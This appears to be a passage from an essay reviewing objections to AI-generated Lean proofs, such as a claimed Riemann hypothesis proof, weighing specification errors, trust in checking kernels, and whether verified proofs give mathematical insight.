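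The objection about specification is that definitions can hide errors. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for any solid with flat faces. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians debated for about a century before they found a definition that excluded such shapes. DeMillo and Lipton warn that AI-written definitions can hide similar problems, and Meta's textbooks showed that the warning is fair. But Euler's proof was informal. Anyone formalising it would have had to define the solids first, and if the definition had allowed picture frames, they could not have completed a valid proof.

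The regress objection is that checking software needs checking too. DeMillo and Lipton cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the papers that OpenAI withdrew. The Collatz case was a real failure of the kernel, but the withdrawn papers had no Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton also include the AI model among the things a reader must trust. But if the kernel is sound and the statement was written separately, the reader doesn't have to trust the model. Sutherland, for example, didn't have to trust Claude's reasoning about the zeta function.

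An unnoticed false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. Rechecking with other kernels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The utility objection is about insight. DeMillo and Lipton say that even if the specification and the checker are perfect, the reader learns only that the proof is verified. A graduate student can't take a new technique from it and apply it elsewhere. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said much the same a year before the Riemann proof. Cutts quotes him as saying that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof and that "I just don't care that that exists".

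De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also want proofs to be intelligible and shareable. Part of their argument is that anyone with the training can, in principle, check a readable proof without relying on someone else's word, whereas a reader of the Riemann result has to rely on software. But they acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A supervisor who wants to avoid errors has little reason to prefer unaided reading. In Inglis and Alcock's study, 12 mathematicians split seven to five over a short proof of an elementary theorem.

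Those who value reliability argue from such failures. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard recalls that he took up Lean after he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that users need to trust only the kernel. Some researchers already wait for a Lean check before they publish. Fortnow reports in his post that in September, Tristan Buckmaster's group released three results on fluid equations with Lean-checked proofs but held back a fourth because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

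DeMillo and Lipton's most useful point for a supervisor may be that AI systems can produce proofs far faster than people can review statements and definitions, and a kernel doesn't speed up that review. They propose that an AI company pick one important result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the floor. The audience couldn't check 17 million lines in an hour, but it could question the definitions and ask why the theorem is worth proving.
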